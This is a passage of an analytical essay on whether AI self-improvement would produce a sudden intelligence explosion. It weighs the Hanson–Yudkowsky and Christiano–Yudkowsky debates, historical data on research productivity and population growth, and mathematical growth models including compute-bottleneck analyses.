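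Yudkowsky answered that growth in population or output is the wrong thing to measure. In his example, a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy, hunts 20% better and replaces the old kind. The number of wolves may then fall, even though evolution has produced a better hunter. The example is fair, but it leaves his theory with few consequences that anyone could check against the historical record. If Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to history, Hanson replied, "I sure hope you have some data you can connect them to."

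### Reference class tennis

Psychologists have good evidence that one kind of comparison improves forecasts. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the first method the "outside view" and the second the "inside view". Hanson described his growth forecast as an outside view and warned readers to expect excuses for treating AI as an exception.

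Yudkowsky objects that this year's Christmas shopping is much like last year's, while self-improving AI is not much like farming. He also says that everyone who takes an outside view of AI seems to choose a different one. Hanson chose economic transitions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law. Someone in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky calls such exchanges "reference class tennis", and says they usually end with someone insisting on their own reference class and quitting the discussion. He thinks people who disagree about causes can look for evidence about them, but he doesn't know what two people should do once each has picked a reference class.

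Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), denies that he ever claimed there was one true analogy. He says the three jumps provide "a useful if weak data-driven prior". They suggest that sudden, lasting increases in overall growth are very rare, that better ways of sharing innovations caused most of them, and that each spread its gains more equally than the last. He grants that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be new. But he argues that dozens of new factors have come and gone over a few million years while growth has jumped only three times, so one more probably won't cause a jump unless there is a specific reason to think it unusually powerful.

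The demand is reasonable, and Yudkowsky would say he has met it. He and those who make it disagree about whether his reason counts before anyone has tested it on another case.

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem, and it predates this debate. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class we put it in. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects several theories besides those that define probability as a frequency, including versions of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. He says the theories that escape the problem leave unclear why probability should guide what we believe and do.

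Hanson's own history shows how large the effect can be. The following calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that jumps arrive at random at a constant average rate:

- There have been three jumps in two million years, or 20,000 centuries. That gives a chance of about 0.015% per century.
- There have been two jumps in the last ten thousand years, or 100 centuries. That gives about 2% per century, which is over a hundred times more.
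- There have been two jumps in about 26 doublings of the economy. At one doubling every 15 years, a century contains nearly seven doublings, which gives a chance of about 40%.

All three figures use the same events. The first counts time from the arrival of humans. The second counts from just before farming, which raises the rate, and neither date is obviously the right one. The third counts time in doublings, as Hanson does when he says that another jump may be overdue. The choice between them still matters after new evidence. Evidence that is three times as likely when a jump is coming as when it isn't would raise the probabilities to about 0.045%, 6% and 67%.

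More data would help if there were many similar cases to predict, but a first intelligence explosion would be an individual case. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but can't solve it for an individual case.

The label "outside view" can hide how little data there is. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, recommends dropping the term in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he found people also using it for extending a trend, trusting experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve reference classes. The other practices gain credibility from experiments that didn't test them. A critical reviewer thought banning the term went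 too far, because people also misuse the word "truth" and nobody proposes dropping it.

Kokotajlo suggests naming the method instead. In his definitions, an analogy is like a reference class with lower standards, because the cases may be very few and the similarities weak. Hanson's three jumps look more like an analogy by this definition, and one reader commented that calling them an outside view overstated the strength of the reasoning. The same reader still found the labels useful for separating arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. That distinction describes Hanson and Yudkowsky fairly well, but it isn't a reason to believe one over the other.

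### Testing the analogies

Philosophers of science have tried to say what separates a good analogy from a bad one. Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), distinguished the similarities between two cases from the causal relations within each case. Paul Bartha developed the idea in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). Roughly, a good analogy requires that the familiar case have a known link, preferably causal, between the features the cases share and the feature we want to predict. The new case also must not differ in a way that would break that link.

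Suppose a drug relieves pain in mice by acting on a certain receptor. If humans also have the receptor, we have some reason to expect the drug to work on us, and irrelevant differences, such as mice having tails, don't weaken the analogy. The analogy fails if humans lack the receptor, however similar the two species are in other ways.

Hanson's prediction about the size of the next jump does badly on the first test. He writes that we don't understand the Industrial Revolution well or know precisely why it happened. Without a cause, he has only a pattern in a few numbers and can't tell which features of farming and industry an AI transition would need to share. He also gives a causal argument for very fast growth that doesn't depend on the comparison with farming: factories can make computer workers far more quickly than people can raise and educate children.

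His prediction that the gains would spread is better supported, because it rests on plausible causes that we can check for in AI. He thinks the gains from industry spread more widely than those from earlier transitions because useful knowledge leaked, competitors shared standards and could copy one another, and firms needed one another's products. Yudkowsky in effect argues that there is a critical difference: an AI that rewrites its own code could keep the improvements to itself and might have little need for trading partners. Whether that would stop the gains from spreading depends on how much a leading AI project relies on published research, outside suppliers and paying customers, and on how easily rivals can copy it.

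The evolution of human intelligence is the easiest to test of the analogies on Yudkowsky's side. Many sceptics expect efforts to raise intelligence to meet steeply diminishing returns. If evolution had met them, he argues, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. By his dates, getting from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and getting from *Homo erectus* to us took only 1.8 million.

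He sees the obvious problem, which is that these species are arbitrary markers and nobody has measured how much intelligence each interval added. So he adds other evidence:

- Brain size, judging by fossils, rose steadily or somewhat faster than steadily.
- Human brains use about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped paying off, evolution should have used more efficient brain designs to save energy. Brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's instead.
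- If each step had been much harder than the last, other species should have had time to nearly catch up with us.
- A mutation with only a tiny advantage will probably die out. For brains to have kept improving through mutations, each successful one must have brought a worthwhile benefit.

Yudkowsky also lists reasons for caution. Competition between early humans probably came to depend more on intelligence, so selection for it may have grown stronger, and a given amount of selection may have produced a smaller gain than the dates suggest. Early humans may also have preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer, which would have made small improvements unusually helpful for reproduction. Finally, we could only observe a planet where intelligence evolved, so our own history may make its evolution look easier than it is.

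Even so, the analogy does reasonably well on the first test. Selection is a known cause of better brains, and biologists have equations for how it works. The evolutionary evidence counts against the claim that intelligence always becomes drastically harder to improve. It is much weaker evidence about returns above the human level, because the record includes nothing more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky is right that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply at just that point, but it could still rise gradually.

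The second test is harder for Yudkowsky. Evolution ran enormous numbers of trials in parallel at no expense, whereas AI researchers have to buy computing power for each experiment, so a shortage of it could slow them in a way that evolution was never slowed. Yudkowsky answers that engineers search far more efficiently. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is no use, while a person can imagine the finished design and work towards it. He infers that improving intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. This is persuasive for problems that can be solved by thinking and less so for those solved mainly by trial and error, and AI research has plenty of both.

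Natural selection acted on brains from outside, at a pace the brains did not control. In Yudkowsky's argument, the improved mind takes over the work of improvement, so each gain speeds up the next. He describes this as folding the curve in on itself. We may learn something about the shape of the original curve from the evolutionary record, but the record contains no example of this folding, which leaves a gap between the evidence and his conclusion.

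The conclusion someone draws from chess programs depends heavily on which part of the evidence they use. Sceptics point out that a fixed program gains Elo rating only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, but better programs also raised ratings. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power, and would be expected to score about 95% of the points in a match between them.

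He sensibly concludes from this that more hardware for the same program and better programs for the same hardware are different investments, and that their returns need not follow the same curve. He wants people to build a single causal model that fits chess, chips, brains and economies together, rather than pick whichever case resembles the future they expect. He had not built such a model in 2013, and proposed it as an open problem. It would also need evidence about AI improving itself, which chess cannot supply because human programmers wrote the better chess programs.

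### When something else happens first

Yudkowsky has even fewer comparison cases than Hanson. In *3rd discussion*, AI researcher Richard Ngo's summary of a conversation between them, Yudkowsky says that for general optimisation processes "we have only two major datapoints", natural selection and humans. He thinks it is better to reason carefully from those than to pretend to have no theory and use one anyway.

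In that 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Ngo criticised Yudkowsky for concentrating on one very powerful abstraction, an optimiser that improves itself, and paying too little attention to how messy such ideas become in the real world. In particular, AI had made great progress without redesigning itself, as companies trained neural networks with far more computing power.

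Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed this, but disagreed that messiness was to blame. He said everyone knows the world is messy, and knowing this helps only if you can tell from it which way your forecast is wrong. He had been arguing about how an already very capable AI could go far beyond human level. Getting good results by "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" (TPUs are Google's AI chips) was a different subject, and it happened first. He compared this to a company that has a sound analysis of how to serve a million users, but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app.

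Ngo thought the distinction between an incorrect argument and a correct argument about the wrong subject was mostly semantic. He argued that anyone who uses an abstraction to forecast events also assumes that nothing else will make it much less relevant. If that assumption is part of the argument and is false, the argument is incorrect. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly.

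Ngo is more convincing about the forecast, but his objection doesn't show that self-improvement would stall once it started. Hanson's forecast depended on a similar assumption, that engineers would copy human brains into computers before they could build human-level AI in any other way. Deep learning overtook that approach too.

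## What the history of technology and growth shows

Both sides also cite long runs of historical data. Sceptics point to research, where each improvement tends to take more effort than the last. Proponents point to human population and output, which grew faster and faster for most of a million years. The two patterns are compatible, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

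### Research gets harder

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat a technology's growth rate as the number of people working on it multiplied by the growth each person produces, which they call research productivity. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on equipment counts too. Across industries, products and individual firms, they find that research effort has risen while productivity has fallen. Their clearest case is Moore's law, where they found that research productivity fell eighteenfold, a result Thorstad cites against Bostrom.

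Chip density alone shows none of this. It doubled every two years throughout because the industry added researchers about as fast as each one became less productive. As an illustration, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level and productivity had depended on density in the same way, density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and the doubling time would have stretched from two years to nearly eight.

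The pattern extends beyond chips. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, notes that a follow-up study found much the same outside the United States. Thorstad reports that developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Clancy compares these results with related work and agrees that improvements mostly require more and more research.

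Drug research has done much worse. According to figures Thorstad cites, US regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Scannell, in an essay for the OECD, puts the fall at roughly a hundredfold. This trend is called "Eroom's law", after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same period, some of the tools that drug researchers use improved about as fast as computer chips, and DNA sequencing improved faster. So individual steps of research can improve enormously while the research as a whole produces far less per dollar.

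The drug figures reflect more than how hard ideas are to find, though, because regulators came to demand more evidence and a new drug has to beat all the good, cheap drugs that already exist. The decline may also be temporary. *The endless frontier?* (2020) reports early signs of a recovery, including a steady rise in approvals and cancer researchers' use of biological markers to target treatments.

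Falling research productivity does not by itself count against an intelligence explosion, as applying Bostrom's model to the chip figures showed. Each doubling of chip density required only about 14% more research effort to maintain the pace, so progress would have accelerated if each doubling had also doubled research effort. In the US economy as a whole, effort had to rise eight- or ninefold to keep growth steady through one doubling of productivity, so growth would have slowed if effort had only doubled. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the prospect of an explosion depends on how much harder, which researchers have since tried to estimate for AI software.

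### A million years of acceleration

A growing population could explain why growth sped up in the past even if research gets harder. The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), argues that for most of history better technology produced more people, who then produced more technology. In the simplest version of his model, everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and anyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people produce inventions at twice the rate. Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises until food runs short, so better farming leads to more people instead of richer ones. Together, these assumptions imply that the percentage growth rate of population rises in proportion to population itself, which is called hyperbolic growth.

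Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. It does well until the last few decades of that period. On average, each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point more population growth per year. But nobody took a census in the Stone Age, and the early figures are partly guesswork. (Hanson reads a similar record as steady growth interrupted by three jumps.)

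Kremer's second test depends less on the ancient figures. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another and from the landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have been more advanced when European ships reconnected them after 1500, and they were. Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania had even simpler technology, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a tiny sample, and they also differed in other ways, such as which animals people could domesticate. Still, the result matches the model's prediction, and Kremer didn't build the model from it.

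Kremer's account explains why some people expect AI to make growth accelerate again. Rich societies mostly turn extra output into higher incomes, not more children, so the old loop no longer operates. But they could turn extra output into more computers, and if computers can do research, the loop would start again. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano holds a view like this. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him describing AI as another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth already under way.

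### The population forecast for November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday*. They fitted a curve to about two dozen estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. Their formula set the population roughly equal to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The predicted population reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, with a stated error of five and a half years either way.

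On that Friday, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
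| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The forecast of an infinite population was surprisingly accurate for decades. Fifteen years after publication, the world had more people than the formula predicted, and after thirty years the formula was still only about 5% out. But by then the growth rate had been diverging from the forecast for two decades. It peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. The total took much longer to show the change because it included everyone born during the years of rapid growth.

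The curve fitted because the loop that Kremer later described was real. It failed because better technology stopped producing a proportionate number of extra people. As countries grew richer, more children survived, more women went to school and contraception spread, and people chose to have smaller families. French birth rates had already hinted at this change by falling for over a century, but their decline hardly showed in the world totals that von Foerster used. His stated error measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the curve went on applying, not whether it would.

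Thorstad uses population growth to argue that proponents of an explosion have to show both that fast growth in intelligence has begun and that it will last. That seems right. He also says that the accelerating growth in population will end with "a relatively modest effect on total population", citing a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion. But by that projection, population will have risen about sevenfold since 1900, which is a large increase.

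### Searching for sudden jumps

A takeoff could also come as a sudden jump, without any earlier acceleration that people could take as a warning. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past jumps in 37 technological trends. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, and found ten events that clearly delivered over a century of progress at once.

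The first nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. They released far more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive, a jump equal to thousands of years of progress at the old rate. The list also includes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones, and the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record.

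The study found ten large jumps in 37 trends, which shows that large jumps happen. But these weren't typical trends. Many were included because someone had suggested that they contained a jump, so the study probably overstates how common large jumps are.

Whether progress looks sudden depends as much on the measure as on the technology. The telegraph cable of 1858 suddenly cut the time for a short message to cross the Atlantic from days to hours or less, but progress in telegraphy as a whole was much more gradual, since people had been sending telegrams over land for years. Another of the ten jumps is the SS *Great Eastern*, a ship far larger than any before it, which was a commercial failure. A builder can set a size record by making something too big to be profitable, but a jump in something customers will pay for is harder to achieve because competitors are already trying.

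### Do smooth trends predict a smooth takeoff?

That last point is central to Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This counts as gradual in the debate, although output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

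He reasons that before anyone can build a machine that transforms the world, someone can build a slightly worse one that is still valuable enough to build and sell. The record of overall growth mostly supports him. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another that most likely fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Both are in the oldest and least reliable data, and the Industrial Revolution did not meet the criterion.

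In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay, then argued about it with Christiano in a long online chat. Yudkowsky agrees that there are always precursors. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that very nearly did, but it produced no useful fraction of the power. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, and grows if it leads to 1.001. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. He says that whatever happens with AI, people will be able to look back and pick out some quantity that rose smoothly all along.

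Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year, but which people can measure only indirectly. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Once someone finds the right measure, it shows the same steady growth in both years.

Something similar had already happened with language models. A reader pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well such models predicted a standard set of text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from that score which abilities would appear at which point. A forecaster could extend the trend and still not know when a model would be able to write a working program.

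Christiano answered by inviting Yudkowsky to name a measure he did care about. He was willing to forecast gradual change in the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does or its score on any current benchmark. Committing to forecasts in advance is a good reply to the charge that gradualists choose their trends after the fact. Yudkowsky mostly did not take up the offer. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from affecting the economy much until it was powerful enough to ignore both. He wrote that in the scenario he thought most likely, the economy keeps growing at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

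They also disagreed about what had caused past jumps. Yudkowsky's main example was the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a fairly small change to the brain led to nuclear reactors and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it had left a large improvement unmade. He argued that AI companies constantly look for useful improvements and would make one like this early. Yudkowsky granted that this should change the curve of AI progress somewhat, but he saw no reason to think it would make the curve smooth. He argued that the human case shows that some small changes in design bring a wide range of new abilities, and that engineers could come across such a change too.

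Christiano explained AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly raised the standard of computer Go, in a similar way. Individual programmers had built most earlier Go programs, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He expected fewer surprises of this kind in a field where companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky answered that investors often overlook the area that turns out to matter. The Wright brothers built a working aeroplane while nearly all the investment in transport went elsewhere.

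Christiano guessed in the chat that competitors would reduce Nvidia's large markup on AI chips, because a lead is hard to keep once a market is valuable enough to attract strong competition. Over the next few years, investment in AI chips soared, but Nvidia's profit margins rose. This is only one company, but it suggests that even heavy investment can take a long time to catch up with a leader.

On self-improvement itself, the disagreement was about timing. Christiano wrote that before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky didn't deny this, but objected that "before" might mean a month or an hour, while Christiano's conclusion needed it to mean years. Events since then have favoured Christiano. In the chat he predicted a succession of poor and then slightly better coding assistants that would speed up programming a great deal before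 anything drastic happened. OpenAI had released its Codex model the month before, and over the next five years such assistants improved in many visible steps. There may still be a threshold further on, but someone who expects one needs a reason to put it there. The nuclear analogy doesn't provide one, because a chain reaction dies out below the threshold, while an AI that can do only part of the research is still useful to the people doing the rest.

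### The search for a bet

Christiano expected AI's usefulness to grow steadily, leading to a very fast but continuous takeoff. Yudkowsky thought steady growth quite possible until shortly before the end. Because "these worlds look the same until you are dead", as Astral Codex Ten puts it, the two men spent much of their chat trying and failing to find predictions that would settle the matter.

Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two. Neither outcome would be evidence for or against a theory that allows both. Christiano made this complaint several times, arguing that Yudkowsky had to say in advance what he expected if he wanted to claim that events had caught gradualists unprepared. They found one result that would count in Christiano's favor, 10% economic growth clearly due to AI, but nothing comparable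 for Yudkowsky, whose distinctive prediction would come true only when it was too late to collect on a bet.

A few months later they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary-school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Christiano gave about 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour him by two to one, at least on questions of this kind.

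The bet's outcome is much weaker evidence about takeoff. The bet was about how soon a particular ability would arrive, and it could arrive early through either steady or sudden progress. A Google DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, one point short of gold. Yudkowsky won the bet on timing, but the results leading up to it look more like the steady progress that Christiano expected.

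### Where the data stop

A forecaster who knew only this history could reasonably start by expecting smaller effects before larger ones. Christiano's four-year test is a fair way to express that expectation, and the record of world output gives it some support. But the jumps that AI Impacts found are a reason not to be very confident in it, and a good argument about how AI research works could outweigh it.

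The data are much less informative about what would happen once AI did most of the research. Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson's cases also applies to chips, crops and drugs, because the people who improved them were not products of the technology. The measured returns therefore show how progress responds when an industry hires more people, and they would apply to AI only if adding or improving AI systems that do research had a similar effect.

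Kremer's history comes closer to AI self-improvement, since earlier inventions helped increase the number of people who made later ones. But each new inventor still took about twenty years to raise and had much the same brain as the previous generation. An AI system that improved its successor could change how well each researcher thinks, how many researchers there are, and how quickly new ones arrive. None of these series includes a period in which all three changed at once.

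Von Foerster had a long record of a real feedback loop in population growth, but his formula left out families' decisions about how many children to have, and the loop broke when millions of them chose to have fewer. In AI, the corresponding link runs from better models to more research. It could weaken if experiments need computing power that better models can't supply, or if companies use their models for something more profitable than research. Population stayed on the fitted curve for twenty years after its growth rate turned down, which suggests that a weakening link in AI would show up in the rate of progress before it showed up in the level.

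## What mathematical models of self-improvement prove

Economists have adapted Kremer's loop between population and invention to AI by replacing people with computers. They can prove that if research works in a certain way, progress will accelerate without limit. The proofs are short and hard to fault. People disagree mainly about whether AI research works as the equations describe.

### The standard model

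Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in a whole economy. Writing ^ for "to the power of", it is:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Applied to AI, the symbols mean the following:

- A is the efficiency of AI software. If a new algorithm does the same work with half the computing power, A doubles.
- Ȧ ("A-dot") is the rate at which A is rising, in units per year.
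- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. It has nothing to do with Chalmers's δ.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.
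- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same researchers produce the same percentage growth for ever. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, so percentage growth falls as A rises.

With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, percentage growth keeps slowing down, so steady growth requires more and more researchers.

In AI, better software could itself supply the extra researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let C be the computing power that runs them. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

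Ȧ = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is just a constant, which we can call k. Writing p for the exponent 1+λ−β, the equation becomes:

Ȧ = k × A^p

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(p−1). As A rises, this rate rises if p is above 1, stays constant if p is 1, which makes growth exponential, and falls if p is below 1. Once the machine does nearly all the work, Bostrom's cases of falling, constant and rising recalcitrance correspond to p = 2, 1 and 0.

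The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when λ/β is above 1. This ratio is r, the returns to research, and it gives the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The figures from Bloom and his co-authors imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and about a third for the US economy. Papers use r for both p and λ/β, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Ord's r is p, while *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses r for the ratio. The two are always on the same side of 1, but otherwise they are different numbers.

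### Three futures that start alike

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, so that A begins by growing at a rate of 100% a year. Let λ be 0.6, and let only β vary:

| β | r | p | A after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.49 | 5.4 | 19 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 55 | 148 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.05 | 12.9 | 3,125 | infinite |

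After one year, the explosive future is only 23% ahead of the one that is slowing down, but after four years it is 165 times ahead. Nobody measures A well enough to tell these futures apart in the first year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that A has been growing between 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of building a model.

The growth rate distinguishes the futures sooner than the level does, as it did with world population. By the end of the first year, the rate has fallen to 83% in the top row and risen to 125% in the bottom row. But a forecaster could learn from such a change only after ruling out growth in staff and computing power as the cause.

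### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the standard model, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this depends on the choice of equation. He adds up the times A takes to rise by each successive small amount. When A is rising at 10 units a year, the next unit takes about a tenth of a year, and at 1,000 units a year it takes about a thousandth. A reaches infinity at a finite date only if these times, continued forever, have a finite total. The total is finite when A rises at a rate proportional to A^p, for any p above 1.

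If A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, it eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite on every date. This equation might apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues sharing ideas. Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord treats it as a fairly narrow possibility, because even slight diminishing returns could bring growth back down to exponential or below.

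Growth that never reaches infinity can still be extremely fast. Suppose a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A and, like the futures in the table, starts out growing at 100% a year. After four years it has multiplied by about 2 followed by 23 zeros, while the curve that reaches infinity at the end of year five has multiplied by only 3,125. For anyone worried about those four years, the curve that never reaches infinity is the greater concern. The other curve overtakes it less than a thousandth of a second before the end of year five.

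Ord's other main result is that A can't reach infinity in finite time if each generation of systems takes a fixed time to produce, because only a finite number of generations fit into that time and each adds a finite amount. The standard model treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a system before it can help to build its successor.

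For example, suppose that growth is proportional to A squared. In the continuous model, with A starting at 1 and k equal to 1 per year, A becomes infinite after one year. If the gains instead arrive once a year, A stays finite but still grows explosively, going from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaching about 3.3 million after five years.

A can reach infinity in a finite time (a vertical asymptote) only if generations get shorter quickly enough. If each takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total eventually passes any limit, so no finite time can hold infinitely many. When the times do have a finite total, the improvements don't need to get bigger, and adding one unit per generation is enough. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires both that the generation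 times have a finite total and that A has no upper limit.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. In his example, AI researchers run on the computers they improve and at first take two years to double computing speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This assumes that every other step in making faster chips, including building the factories, speeds up too.

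Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines might take decades.

He considers it plausible that growth would go through several phases. Capability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over the work, generations would get shorter and growth would accelerate. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, at a much faster rate, until it levelled off. If each generation doubles capability and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth goes from twofold to 4,096-fold a year. Growth would therefore still be very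 fast after it stopped accelerating.

This also affects how to read early data. Suppose some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would remain finite at every date, even though a hyperbola fitted to the first three months would reach infinity on a particular date.

### When computing power runs short

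The standard model includes the number of researchers but not their experiments. An AI company with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips may have far more ideas than it can test, though it may reach that point gradually. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), not the Charles Jones of the equation, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

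Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace labour in Jones's equation with "research effort", which combines labour with computing power for experiments. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Substitution is easy if σ is above 1, perhaps because careful thought can replace most experiments, but if σ is below 1, substitution is poor and a shortage of chips limits what extra researchers can contribute.

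The table below applies their formula with equal weight on the two inputs. It shows the factor by which research effort rises when AI labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | no limit |

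With ten times the labour, the rows for 0.83 and 1 are close together, although only the 0.83 row has a ceiling. With a million times the labour, they differ by a factor of about 40.

Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for an explosion in each case. If substitution is easy, λ must still be greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ times the weight on labour must be greater than β. Take the earlier example, in which a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4 produced infinity at year five. With a weight of one half, the product is only 0.3, so p falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and there is no explosion. Davidson and Houlden assume this middle case and include the weight on labour in their r.

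If substitution is poor, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

Limits on parallel work can have just as large an effect. Halving λ from 0.6 to 0.3 also halves r, from 1.5 to 0.75. But λ describes the effect of adding more researchers at once. One researcher thinking twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so a low λ may understate what faster AI could do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises a similar objection to measurements of σ from other industries, which capture the effect of adding more workers rather than smarter ones.

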